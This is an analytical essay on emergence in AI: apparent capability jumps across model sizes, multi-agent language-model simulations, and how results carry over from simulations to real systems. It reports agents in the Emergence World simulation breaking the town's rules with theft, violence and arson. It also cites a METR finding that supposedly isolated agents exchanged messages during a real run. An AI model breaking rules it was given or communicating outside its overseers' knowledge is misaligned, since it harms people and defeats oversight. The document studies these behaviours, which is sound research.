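Published graphs of ability against model size usually show one training run per size, which can make a steady rise in the chance of learning a skill look like a sudden jump in ability. Suppose this chance rises from 10 to 40 to 90 per cent over three model sizes. With one run at each size, the most likely result is failure at the two smaller sizes and success at the largest.

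In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sums with up to 35 digits and tested them on sums with 40. At each size, they trained 200 networks that differed only in their random seeds. At many sizes, the networks split into one group that could do the 40-digit sums and another that mostly failed. As the networks got larger, the most common result jumped, but the average and the share of successful runs rose more gradually.

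The one real threshold was at three layers. No network with fewer layers learned to handle the longer sums, but some three-layer networks did. Most runs did not succeed until the networks were much larger, so training only one network at each size would have led to too high an estimate of the threshold.

Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous score, the loss on the worst digit of each answer. This score is still strict, because one bad digit determines it, but it shows that the result does not depend on an all-or-nothing cut-off.

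Training hundreds of large models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues ran their test on real language models by taking Qwen2.5, a family of open models, and randomly resetting the last attention layer and the output layer. They did this 80 times for each set-up, then continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the runs with the half-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One group scored almost zero because it did not produce valid answers to multiple-choice questions, and the other scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. With 1.5 billion parameters, every run scored around chance or better.

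The groups differed in whether they had learned the format of the exam, so the result is weak evidence about knowledge or reasoning. All the runs also started from the same pretrained network, so they may not show how much independently trained models would vary.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared independently trained Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size and checkpoints saved throughout training. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence of digits that had already appeared once. All ten models succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, but some smaller ones never did. Models of the same size learned the task at quite different times, and larger ones learned it earlier on average.

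In the plotted training run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two saved copies of the model that were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. This measure is continuous and covers only one token, so the scoring objection doesn't explain the jump.

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues also gave the last copy that failed the attention patterns of the next copy, leaving everything else alone. Changing 16 attention heads was enough to recover most of the improvement. Some of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and others to find what should be copied, the same combination that makes up an induction head. The difficulty of learning where to attend had apparently held the models back.

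Baherwani and colleagues used cellular automata to vary how hard it is to find the relevant cells, which are always the three cells above. Transformers learned smoothly on short rows, but on longer rows the loss stayed flat and then fell abruptly. At 512 cells, the networks made no progress unless the researchers steered their attention towards the right cells, in which case they learned immediately. An abrupt gain can therefore occur even when the rule stays simple and only the search gets harder.

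### Forecasting abilities from loss

If abilities depended closely on average loss, developers could predict them from its smooth curve. But in 2022, Wei and colleagues found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell in small models whose accuracy was still near chance, and this decrease did not indicate the model size at which accuracy would start to rise.

Zhao and colleagues' Qwen experiment adds another difficulty. The general training losses of the 80 runs were distributed in one smooth hump, while their losses on exam questions fell into separate groups. Runs with similar general loss could differ in whether they were able to take the exam, so general loss could not predict a particular run's outcome. A developer could still try to estimate the probability of success at each model size, but this takes many runs, and developers of very large models usually have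 only one.

Other methods look for signs of the ability itself. Snell and colleagues (2024), cited by Zhao and colleagues, trained smaller models specifically on a task and found that the ability sometimes appeared earlier. Lubana and colleagues propose measuring the structure that several tasks depend on. In their invented language, grammar and verb matching improved shortly before unscrambling did, so these measures gave some warning. It isn't obvious how to apply either method to a skill that nobody has thought to test.

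### Predictions that separate the models

The models can all produce a curve that is flat and then rises, so the shape of the curve does not tell us which is right. Their other predictions differ more:

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Result on language models |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing scoring | Jumps disappear under continuous scores | True of the GPT-3 and LaMDA tasks re-scored; false for copying in Pythia |
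| Percolation | The transition moves as √(*nm*) | No test; correct for one ability in an invented language and wrong for another |
| Quantisation | Each quantum appears abruptly, and the exponents for size and data are linked | Most tokens in Pythia improve at several sizes; one exponent fits better than the other |
| Chance differences between runs | Runs of one size form two groups, and the share that succeed rises gradually | Two groups in partly reset Qwen models; success more frequent in larger Pythia models |
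| Search for attention patterns | Supplying the pattern supplies the ability | Mostly true for copying and similar tasks in Pythia |

Percolation and quantisation make different predictions about the invented language, but quantisation's prediction depends on what counts as a quantum. If each pair of object and property is a quantum, four times as many properties make each pair a quarter as frequent, and learning should take about four times as long. If each class is a quantum, there should be no delay. Lubana and colleagues measured a twofold delay for descriptions, which favours percolation under either definition, and an eightfold delay for unscrambling, which fits none of these predictions.

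Percolation doesn't easily explain variation between seeds. In a large network of links, the cluster forms at almost the same density every time, so models trained from different seeds should acquire an ability after seeing about the same amount of text. The Pythia models instead learned to copy sequences at different points in training. Copying a sequence doesn't involve matching objects with properties, though, so percolation might still describe other abilities.

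### Why scale is unlike temperature

Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities by the shape of a graph and acknowledged that there were few compelling explanations for them. They did not identify a quantity inside the models that changes at the transition, just as magnetisation changes when a magnet cools. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences, therefore gives their paper too much credit when it says that the phase transition is "more than just a physics metaphor" for language models because they made it rigorous.

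Krakauer and colleagues give three reasons for doubting the comparison. First, a physical transition separates two well-defined phases, such as liquid and solid. It is unclear whether a model's abilities have phases, especially if the jump becomes a gradual rise under a different scoring method.

They also point out that temperature is a single number, whereas "scale" refers to billions of interdependent parameters, an enormous amount of interdependent text, or both. Two models of the same scale may differ in ways that matter. Pure water has only one freezing point at a given pressure, but different models can gain the same ability at different scales. On one set of arithmetic problems in Wei and colleagues' data, GPT-3 rose above chance at 13 billion parameters, while LaMDA needed 68 billion and about five times as much computation.

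Their remaining reason, which also underlies their objection to the word "emergence", is that a jump in a score is not evidence of a new internal organisation. They find unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on image-recognition networks more persuasive, because the statistics of the networks' weights changed form at the size where the error peaked. The attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues transplanted are also evidence of an internal change, but they involve a few heads and simple tasks, in models with at most 410 million parameters.

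## Simple models of populations of AI agents

Comparisons with physics are easier to defend when the parts are whole models. An AI agent is a language model that a program repeatedly prompts with a description of the agent's situation, carrying out the replies as actions. A group of agents running on one model looks rather like a cellular automaton, because all the units have the same fixed function and affect one another through messages that researchers can record. But each agent can do a good deal alone, and its training text includes much of what people have written about groups, so it is harder to tell what the interaction has added.

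### The naming game

The naming game is a standard model of how a group can settle on a shared word without a leader. Each agent keeps a list of words for some object. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker says a word from its list to a randomly chosen hearer. If the word is new to the hearer, the hearer adds it to its list. If the hearer already has the word, both agents delete all their other words. A short run with three agents might go like this:

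| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | (none) |
| Agent 1 says A to agent 3 | A | B | A |
| Agent 2 says B to agent 3 | A | B | A, B |
| Agent 1 says A to agent 3 | A | B | A |
| Agent 3 says A to agent 2 | A | A, B | A |
| Agent 1 says A to agent 2 | A | A | A |

Agents interact only in pairs, yet the whole group settles on one word. Different random pairings could have led the group to a different word.

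Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, replaced these simple agents with language models. Most of their populations had 24 agents running on the same model, which was Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The program repeatedly paired two agents at random and asked each to pick one of ten letters. If they picked the same letter, both gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent saw its last five interactions in its prompt but was not told that it belonged to a population.

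Populations of all four models settled on a single letter. Three did so by the 15th population round (a unit of time adjusted for the number of agents), and Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 agents agreed at a similar speed. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this emergence because purely local interactions coordinated the whole population without any central institution.

### Collective bias

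Some letters became the convention much more often than others, even though the program shuffled the list every time. This was partly because individual Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents already preferred some of the ten letters on their first choice. Flint Ashery and colleagues therefore ran a version with only two letters, Q and M, where none of the models had a statistically significant preference at the start. The populations still favoured one letter over the other.

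Measurements of Llama 3.1 show how the preference for M developed. Agents with no history chose M 50.8 per cent of the time. In their second interaction, they nearly always repeated a letter that had just succeeded and switched after a failure, which favoured neither letter. In the third, they chose M 56.3 per cent of the time, averaged over the eight most likely histories. One pair of histories accounts for much of the difference. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. As agents meet M more often, they succeed with it more often, so the preference grows.

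The individual agents therefore did have a bias, but it appeared only once they had interactions to remember, so it is slightly misleading to say that unbiased agents produced a biased group. A test with an empty history could not detect this bias, but a more thorough test of a single agent could. With two letters, each remembered interaction can take four forms, so there are only 4⁵ = 1,024 possible histories of five interactions, and Flint Ashery and colleagues measured the agents' choices for all of them. The result resembles an automaton's rule table, with probabilities instead of fixed outputs. Finding out how a population of agents following that table behaves still requires a simulation, so the collective bias is a fair example of weak emergence in Bedau's sense.

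### Committed minorities

Once a population had agreed on a letter, the researchers added agents that always used the other one. Theoretical models of the naming game suggest that a committed minority can overturn a convention when it makes up 10 to 40 per cent of the population, and in an experiment with people the figure was about 25 per cent.

For language models, the critical size ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3 (one agent in 48) to 67 per cent with Llama 2 (16 agents in 24, a majority). The size depended on which letter the population had already agreed on, because the letter that populations tended to favour was harder to replace. Llama 3.1 populations that started with a consensus on the less favoured letter abandoned it even without committed agents.

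The two extremes differ in memory length as well as in model. The Llama 3 agents remembered three interactions instead of five, and a shorter memory may make a convention easier to displace. Still, the range is so wide that neither the 25 per cent found in people nor a figure from one language model is a reliable guide to how many hostile agents another population could withstand.

### Did the models already know the game?

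Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that the agreement may be much less interesting than it looks. They pointed out that the simulation's code keeps only the last matched word after a success, which makes repeating that word trivial. They also suspected that the models' training data described such games, in which case the agents might be reproducing published findings rather than organising themselves. When they showed the prompt to 14 language models and asked what it resembled, most identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, but fewer predicted that everyone would converge.

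In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answered that the deletion rule is a standard part of the naming game and treats all words alike, so it cannot explain a preference for one of them. They also asked several models whether the prompt described a single opponent or a population, and the models always answered that it described a single opponent. Repeating a successful choice is a good strategy against one opponent, but in a population it can lock different pairs into different words.

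A small calculation supports the reply. Suppose agents strictly followed the two habits measured in Llama 3.1's second interaction, repeating their letter after a match and taking their partner's letter after a mismatch. A match would change nothing, and a mismatch would make the two agents swap letters. The number of agents using each letter would stay the same, so a mixed population could never agree. Consensus has to come from how the agents weigh several remembered interactions, which the recommendation the models recited does not cover.

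The critique remains a serious problem for anyone who wants to use language models as stand-ins for people, since the habits behind the agreement probably come from human text. It matters less for predicting how AI agents will behave, because deployed agents have the same training. Even then, a game that resembles thousands of published experiments may be a poor guide to how agents behave in situations that no one has written about.

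### Following the majority

In the naming game, an agent learns about the group through one partner at a time. In mean-field models, every unit instead responds to the average of all the others. The Curie–Weiss model, the simplest mean-field model of a magnet, consists of atoms that each point up or down and tend to align with the majority.

To apply it to opinions, let *m* be the share of agents that hold opinion A minus the share that hold opinion B. It is 1 if all hold A, −1 if all hold B, and 0 if they are evenly split. An agent that reconsiders chooses A with probability

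*P*(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(*βm*)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number *β* is the strength of the majority's pull. At *β* = 0 the agent tosses a coin, and at very high *β* it always joins the majority.

The average opinion of agents that have just reconsidered is tanh(*βm*), which is close to *βm* when the group is nearly evenly split. If *β* is below 1, this is smaller than *m*, and any small majority fades. If *β* is above 1, a small majority grows until *m* = tanh(*βm*). A large group therefore has a phase transition at *β* = 1:

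| *β* | Chance of joining a 60 per cent majority | Eventual split in a large group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 50 : 50 |
| 1.2 | 62% | 83 : 17 |
| 2.0 | 69% | 98 : 2 |

Unanimity requires a stronger pull. Even when all the others agree, an agent dissents with probability of about *e*^(−2*β*). If all *N* agents reconsider once, about *Ne*^(−2*β*) of them will dissent, and this number is below 1 only if

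*β* > ½ ln *N*.

The threshold is about 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) tested whether language models behave like this. Each group started evenly split between two meaningless opinions, "k" and "z". At each step, a randomly chosen agent saw a list of all the other agents and their opinions, then picked its own. The formula fitted the choices of nine of the ten models. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, tended to go slightly against small majorities.

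In groups of 50, agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached unanimity in all 20 simulations, while those on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, *β* fell as the group grew, so each had a critical size at which *β* dropped below the threshold for unanimity. This size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, *β* was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

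A one-parameter S-curve will fit many kinds of behaviour, so the fit alone is modest evidence. The time that groups took to agree is a better test. For GPT-4 Turbo, this time grew slowly with group size, as the magnet model predicts for *β* = 3.75. The model replaced the details of the agents with one number and still predicted what the group would do, which is the kind of coarse-graining that Krakauer and colleagues ask for. But De Marzo and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo only once with 1,000 agents, so the evidence at the largest size is thin.

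The model also depends on the opinions having no meaning, as with "k" and "z". When De Marzo and colleagues called them "yes" and "no" instead, the agents strongly preferred "yes" and the formula no longer fitted. Most real decisions are between options that do have meaning.

De Marzo and colleagues compare the critical sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 relationships, and conclude that some models coordinate on a larger scale than informal human groups. But nobody gave people the same task, and maintaining 200 relationships is very different from reading a list of 200 opinions. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling (2026)* attributes the limit to perception. Agents recognise a large majority in a list of any length, but a small majority becomes harder to detect as the list grows. The paper cites De Marzo and colleagues' critical size for Llama 3 70B as about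 50 rather than 30, and describes it as the size at which *β* falls to 1. This criterion is easier to meet than unanimity, which may explain the larger number.

The naming game fits the perception account. Its agents read at most five past interactions regardless of population size, and populations of 200 agreed about as quickly as small ones. If perception is the limit, giving each agent the totals instead of the full list should let much larger groups agree. The critical size would then depend on both the model and how information is presented to it, so a developer could change the critical size without changing the model.

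### Cells that hold text

*LOGOS-CA* (Utimula, 2026) uses a language model as the update rule of a cellular automaton. Each cell of a square grid holds a description in ordinary language. At every step, the model reads each cell's description and those of its eight neighbours, then writes that cell's next description. All the cells update at once, as in the simulation that misled researchers about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

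Utimula first checked the system against a known rule, a simple forest fire in which a tree with a burning neighbour catches fire, a burning cell turns to ash, and ash and empty ground don't change. On an 11 × 11 grid, GPT-4o and GPT-5 reproduced the fire perfectly. GPT-5-mini made occasional formatting errors. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano made errors from the first step, and their cells later stopped following the rule altogether.

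In the other experiment, which had almost no rule, the central cell of a 25 × 25 grid "generates random characters in the surrounding cells", and the other cells were empty space. With GPT-5-mini, the descriptions grew long and legalistic and had nearly stopped changing by step 20, while with GPT-5-nano they stayed short and kept changing. This difference appeared in all three runs of each model.

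Some GPT-5-nano cells also came to use single letters as states. Utimula could trace how this happened because every description was recorded. At step 2, one cell held "a randomly generated character (for example, 'A')". Descriptions like this spread to neighbouring cells, and at step 5 a cell simply contained the character "A", which had been only an example in the earlier description.

New building blocks seem to appear spontaneously here, but GPT-5-mini produced none under the same instructions. Utimula concludes that when the rules leave room for interpretation, a result may come from the choice of model rather than the phenomenon being simulated. Researchers can check a simulated forest fire against its rule, but they have no correct outcome to compare with when a cell generates random characters. Repeating the experiment with other models is a safeguard, but an expensive one, since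 a single run on the 25 × 25 grid cost up to $92.

### A comparison model for capable units

A cell in the Game of Life cannot do anything useful alone, so anything a large pattern computes must come from the way the cells interact. Ferreira (2026), in *Cognitive Cells*, points out that this reasoning fails for groups of language models. If 16 agents solve a problem together, one of them might have solved it alone, or they might have done equally well by answering separately and taking a vote. Ferreira argues that to demonstrate emergence in such groups, researchers should compare them with a model that has no interaction.

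The simplest comparison is a majority vote. If each agent is right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 15 agents is right 79 per cent of the time. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, however. If *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, *N* agents are worth only

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Ferreira measured a correlation of 0.58 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters on arithmetic problems. Sixteen copies are then worth about 1.65 independent agents, and no number of copies is worth more than 1.72. A model with 3 billion parameters was slightly more accurate, but its errors had a correlation of 0.92, so voting could add almost nothing.

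This formula treats answers only as right or wrong, so it can set too low a baseline. In one test, single agents were right 47 per cent of the time, and the formula predicts that voting would lower accuracy. The vote was right 63 per cent of the time, because the wrong answers were scattered and the correct one still got the most votes. A fair comparison therefore uses real votes from the same agents at the same cost.

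Ferreira tested three popular ways of letting agents interact: debating, writing on a shared board, and revising one another's answers in a chain. On 60 arithmetic problems, each method scored 50 per cent, while a vote among 16 agents scored 52 per cent. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from interaction, and larger models may make better use of a debate. But a study that compared these groups only with a single agent could easily have mistaken the gains from asking more than once for gains from interaction.

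As a stronger test, Ferreira proposes tasks that no single agent can do, such as combining evidence too long for one agent's memory. If every agent always fails alone, a vote among them also fails, so any success must come from interaction. Neither of the two models passed reliably, because the agents lost track of facts as they relayed them. Even a pass would not show whether anything unplanned had happened, because engineers could have designed the division of labour themselves.

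The same comparison shows which naming-game results depend on interaction. If 24 agents each chose between Q and M at random, without interacting, they would all agree about once in 8 million tries, so interaction clearly produced the consensus. But when Flint Ashery and colleagues offered the whole alphabet, nearly every agent chose A before interacting with any others, and the population always settled on A. The agents' individual preference is enough to explain that agreement.

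### Emergence World

A more elaborate simulation attracted wide attention in May 2026. The company Emergence AI put ten agents in a virtual town with more than 40 locations, live news and weather, and over 120 tools, which the agents could use to vote, earn energy, write diaries or commit arson. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson. Five copies of the town ran for up to 15 days. In four of them, all the agents used the same model, and the fifth had a mixture. Emergence AI's *Emergence World* gives these results:

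| Model | Recorded crimes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents survived |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crimes still rising at the end |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | Population died out after about 4 days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | Population died out within 7 days |
| Mixture | 352 | Seven agents died |

The press largely treated this as a ranking. Angelo (2026) named the winner in the headline, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, and the news site Infobae reported the contrast between worlds without mentioning repeat runs.

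Emergence AI says it ran each configuration "several times", without giving a number, and that the published figures come from one representative run. Details varied between runs, but each world's broad behaviour was consistent. The company says it does not present the results as causal claims about the models.

One published run per condition is enough to show that something can happen. For instance, agents running on Claude committed crimes in the mixed world, so good behaviour among copies of the same model does not guarantee good behaviour alongside other models. But one run can't show how often something happens. The agents shared a town and reacted to one another, so the 683 crimes are not independent observations, and the sample size is the number of towns. If "several" means three, even three orderly runs out of three are weak evidence, because a model whose towns fell into disorder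 in 63 per cent of runs would still produce that result 5 per cent of the time.

The totals are also hard to compare because the populations lived for different lengths of time. Gemini's and Grok's agents both committed about 46 crimes a day. The agents running on GPT-5-mini committed almost none, but they also failed to do what they needed to survive. Three of the four models are their developers' lighter versions, so the results are weak evidence about which company's best model is safest.

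Emergence AI also claims to have seen tipping points at which societies either coordinate fully or collapse. In the magnet model, researchers can vary *β* gradually and find the value at which consensus appears, but the five worlds differed in which model the agents used, which researchers cannot vary gradually. The agents also need energy to survive, so a sudden collapse might simply mean that they ran out at about the same time. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the platform, suggests that a world's first week may predict its later course. Testing this would require many runs of each kind of world, including some that turn out differently from the rest.

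### Checking agent simulations against reality

In 2025, Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg reviewed social simulations built on language models in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* They found that researchers had paid too little attention to validation, which means checking that a simulation matches the system it represents. Many studies tested only whether people found the agents' behaviour believable. Language models are especially good at producing believable behaviour, so this is a weak test, as it was for Reynolds's flocks. They also warned that language models may make the old problems of such simulations worse, because it is hard to work out why an agent acted as it did.

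Most of the reviewed simulations were meant to represent people. A simulation of AI agents has the advantage that it can use the same model and prompts as the real system. The remaining differences are then mostly in the agents' surroundings: which tools they have, what is at stake, and who can communicate with whom. Designers can be wrong about who can communicate even in their own systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on a large scale during a real run. A simulation that treated those agents as independent would have misrepresented the group, even if it described each agent accurately.

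## When a result carries over from a simulation to a learned system

A simulation of AI agents can run the same language model as its target system. A cellular automaton and a language model share nothing at that level of detail, so reasoning from one to the other needs a different justification. Physicists learn much about fluids from automata that look nothing like collections of molecules, and philosophers have tried to explain why this works. Their explanation sets a demanding standard for comparisons with AI. Experiments on the internals of trained networks can also test such comparisons, although these tests are easier to pass than they first seemed.

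### Minimal models and universality

A lattice gas is an automaton in which particles hop along the lines of a grid and change direction when they meet. Averaging over many cells gives a density and a momentum for each region, and these averages behave much like those of a real fluid. When the gas flows through a channel, for example, its speed varies across the channel in the same parabola as slow, smooth flow in a pipe. Halfway from the centre to the wall, the gas moves at 75 per cent of its central speed.

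*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* sets out and defends Robert Batterman and Collin Rice's 2014 account of minimal models, which uses the lattice gas as its main example. A minimal model is a caricature that keeps only what is essential to some large-scale behaviour. Batterman and Rice thought that for a model to explain its target, someone has to show that the details missing from the model make no difference. They did not think it was enough for the two to have certain features in common, which is the usual view of why a model explains its target.

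Physicists can sometimes use universality classes to show that a result carries over from one system to another. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* defines a universality class as a set of systems that behave alike despite physical differences, even drastic ones. To find a system's class, physicists repeatedly apply a transformation that removes small-scale detail, such as replacing each block of cells with its average. Systems that end up at the same fixed point, where the transformation no longer changes anything, belong to the same class.

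The bell curve is a simple example of universality. Suppose we take a random quantity with an average of zero, add two independent copies of it, divide by √2, and repeat. Each round halves the excess kurtosis, a standard measure of shape that is 0 for the bell curve, −2 for a coin toss and about −1.27 for the roll of a die. After ten rounds, it is −0.002 for the coin and −0.001 for the die, and the difference between them has almost disappeared. But if extreme values are so common that the variance is infinite, the procedure never leads to the bell curve. We therefore need an argument or a measurement, not just a vague resemblance, to show that a system belongs to a universality class.

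For fluids, the corresponding analysis identifies three features that matter: particles interact only locally, collisions conserve certain quantities, and the system has enough symmetry. The exact forces between molecules do not matter. An early lattice gas on a square grid conserved both particles and momentum, but it had too little symmetry, so its large-scale flow depended on the direction of the grid lines. A hexagonal grid fixed this, which shows that the grid's shape matters even though it looks like an arbitrary detail of the simulation.

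The philosopher Marc Lange raised three objections in 2015. If a model explains a fluid because both belong to the same class, the fluid should explain the model too, but no scientist explains a simple model by citing a messy real system. Membership of the class also looks like just another feature the two share, and Batterman and Rice had rejected explanations based on shared features. Finally, Lange saw no reason why an explanation must answer every further question it raises. A symmetry, for example, can explain a fluid's behavior even if nobody knows why the fluid has that symmetry.

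*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* replies that Batterman and Rice wanted to explain a pattern shared by many systems, so neither the model nor any single fluid explains it. On the point about further questions, the paper notes that without the argument about irrelevant details, we could not rule out that the match between a lattice gas and a fluid is a coincidence.

Lange may well be right about what "explanation" requires, but it is reasonable to demand an argument about the missing details before inferring from a simulation to an untested system, because the inference fails if one of those details matters. *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) adds that the physicists' transformation cannot answer Batterman and Rice's questions by itself. Measurement is surely part of what is missing, because mathematics can show how every system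 with certain features behaves, but only observation can show that a particular real system has those features. The sandpile model failed for round grains of rice because real grains gather momentum, which the automaton leaves out.

*Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* proposes that idealised models are justified in general by belonging to the same universality class as the systems they represent. By that standard, most analogies between automata and language models are unproven. The argument for fluids doesn't transfer, because attention can connect distant tokens in a single layer and a transformer has no obvious counterpart to the conservation of momentum. The best candidate for an analogy that meets the standard is the magnet-like formula for agents that follow a majority. It fitted nearly all the language models that De Marzo and colleagues tested, so most of the differences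 between those models probably don't matter for this behaviour. The formula failed when the options were "yes" and "no", so the meaning of the options does matter.

### Agreement between different models

Biologists rarely have a theorem showing which details are irrelevant, so they often compare several models instead. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the ecologist Richard Levins argued that if models with different simplifications give the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. Michael Weisberg developed the idea in *Robustness Analysis* (2006). On his account, researchers find a result that several models share, identify the structure responsible for it, and vary the models to see when the result no longer holds.

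His main example comes from fishing. Let *V* be the number of prey and *P* the number of predators. In the simplest model,

d*V*/d*t* = *rV* − *aVP*

d*P*/d*t* = *baVP* − *mP*,

where *r* is the growth rate of the prey, *a* is the rate at which predators catch them, *b* is the number of new predators per prey eaten, and *m* is the death rate of the predators. The populations rise and fall in cycles, with average values of *m*/(*ba*) prey and *r*/*a* predators. Fishing that removes both kinds at the rate *f* lowers *r* by *f* and raises *m* by *f*. The averages become

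(*m* + *f*)/(*ba*) prey and (*r* − *f*)/*a* predators.

With *r* = 1, *m* = 0.5, *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1, there are on average 500 prey and 100 predators. Fishing both indiscriminately at a rate of 0.25 changes the averages to 750 prey and 75 predators, which doubles the number of prey per predator. The mathematician Vito Volterra used this result to explain why predators made up a larger share of the catch in the Adriatic after the First World War had interrupted fishing.

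The equations are crude, but the result also holds when a limited food supply caps the number of prey. Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman later found the same result in simulations that track each animal separately. This makes it unlikely that the result comes only from simplifications in the equations.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued in 1993 that models can agree because they all share a false assumption. This is a serious problem for AI research, where experiments are easy to repeat but it is hard to vary everything that might matter. The pretraining gains from automaton data appeared with several random seeds, but every run used the same scale for the initial embeddings. To show that a result is robust, researchers have to vary the assumption responsible for it, and they don't know in advance which one that is.

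Weisberg answered by treating a robust result as a conditional claim that a system with the common structure will show the property if nothing else interferes. Showing that a real system has that structure takes separate evidence. Robustness analysis therefore gives more reason to trust a simulation result about a class of models, but it does not show that a language model belongs to that class.

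A simulation can show how something could happen without showing how it does happen. In Reynolds's boids, for example, each bird reacts to flockmates within a fixed distance. Ballerini and colleagues reconstructed the positions of starlings flying over Rome and reported in 2008 that each bird instead responds to its nearest six or seven neighbours, however far away they are. Both rules produce flocks, but they make different predictions about what happens when a falcon attacks and the birds spread out, because under the distance rule a bird can lose touch with the others. A model that has only shown how flocking is possible is a poor guide to situations where the two rules predict different behaviour.

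### Order from simple parts and order from data

Even a robust result may not carry over between the two kinds of emergence that Krakauer and colleagues distinguish. "Knowledge-out" emergence comes from simple, nearly identical parts, while "knowledge-in" emergence occurs in systems that absorb facts and rules from their surroundings. Their example of knowledge-out emergence is a quartz crystal, which produces a voltage under pressure. This property comes from how large numbers of silicon and oxygen atoms bond, not from design, learning or natural selection. The biologist Stuart Newman drew a similar contrast between "generic" and "genetic" order.

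The distinction counts against analogies with automata in two ways. First, a lattice gas behaves like a fluid partly because its particles are interchangeable, so averaging over many of them loses nothing important. But averaging over a trained network's weights may destroy the information that matters, because each weight can play a different role.

If a group of language models elects a leader, the election may have emerged from their interaction, or the models may be imitating the many elections in their training text. Both explanations fit the observed behaviour, so Krakauer and colleagues want evidence from inside the network.

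Critics who doubt that results from simple simulations carry over to learned systems still accept that some large-scale properties of knowledge-in systems can be described without the small-scale details. Their examples are ant trails, flocking and the chemical patterns that Turing proposed. Birds are products of a long evolutionary history, yet a few rules about distance and direction capture a good deal of how a flock moves. Whether a simple model works depends on whether the parts behave alike in the respect it describes. Copies of one language model are more alike than any two birds, so a simple model may describe a population of agents well even if it explains nothing about the weights inside each agent.

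Researchers can also vary the training data. The transformers that Lee and colleagues trained on automata developed induction heads without any text, so models can learn this structure from data other than human writing. If a property disappears when the relevant knowledge is missing from the training data, the knowledge-in explanation becomes more likely. Such experiments are too expensive for the largest models, and it is hard to be sure that trillions of tokens contain no trace of a topic.

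We can therefore still draw inferences from automata to language models despite this distinction, but the burden of proof is on whoever draws them, because a similar-looking pattern has at least one good alternative explanation. The most direct way to choose between the explanations is to intervene inside the network.

### Swapping internal states

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a framework for testing whether a small model captures the steps inside a large network. Its example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The solver sees two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural hypothesis is that the solver first judges each pair separately and then compares the two judgements.

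Suppose each object is a 0 or a 1. A small network can solve the task with four internal units. With inputs *x*₁ to *x*₄, and any negative result replaced by 0, the units compute

*h*₁ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, *h*₂ = *x*₂ − *x*₁, *h*₃ = *x*₃ − *x*₄ and *h*₄ = *x*₄ − *x*₃.

At most one of *h*₁ and *h*₂ is 1, and only when the first pair differs. The same is true of *h*₃ and *h*₄ for the second pair. The network outputs "yes" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ equals *h*₃ + *h*₄. According to the hypothesis, *h*₁ and *h*₂ together represent whether the first pair differs.

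To test this, researchers run the network on a base input and a source input, copy *h*₁ and *h*₂ from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish. This procedure is an interchange intervention:

| Run | Input | *h*₁, *h*₂ | *h*₃, *h*₄ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 0 0 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | No |
| Source | 1 0 1 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | No |
| Base with *h*₁ and *h*₂ from the source | 0 0 0 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Yes |

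The hypothesis predicts the "yes". According to the judgement from the source, the first pair differs. The second pair in the base input also differs, so the two relations match. Neither original run produced a "yes", so the swap can't have worked by just carrying over the source's answer.

The general condition resembles the one for an exact coarse-graining of an automaton, with interventions in place of time steps. Let *L* be the network, *H* the small model and τ the mapping from the network's states to the small model's. For every permitted intervention *i* on the network, with a matching intervention ω(*i*) on the small model,

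τ(result of running *L* under *i*) = result of running *H* under ω(*i*).

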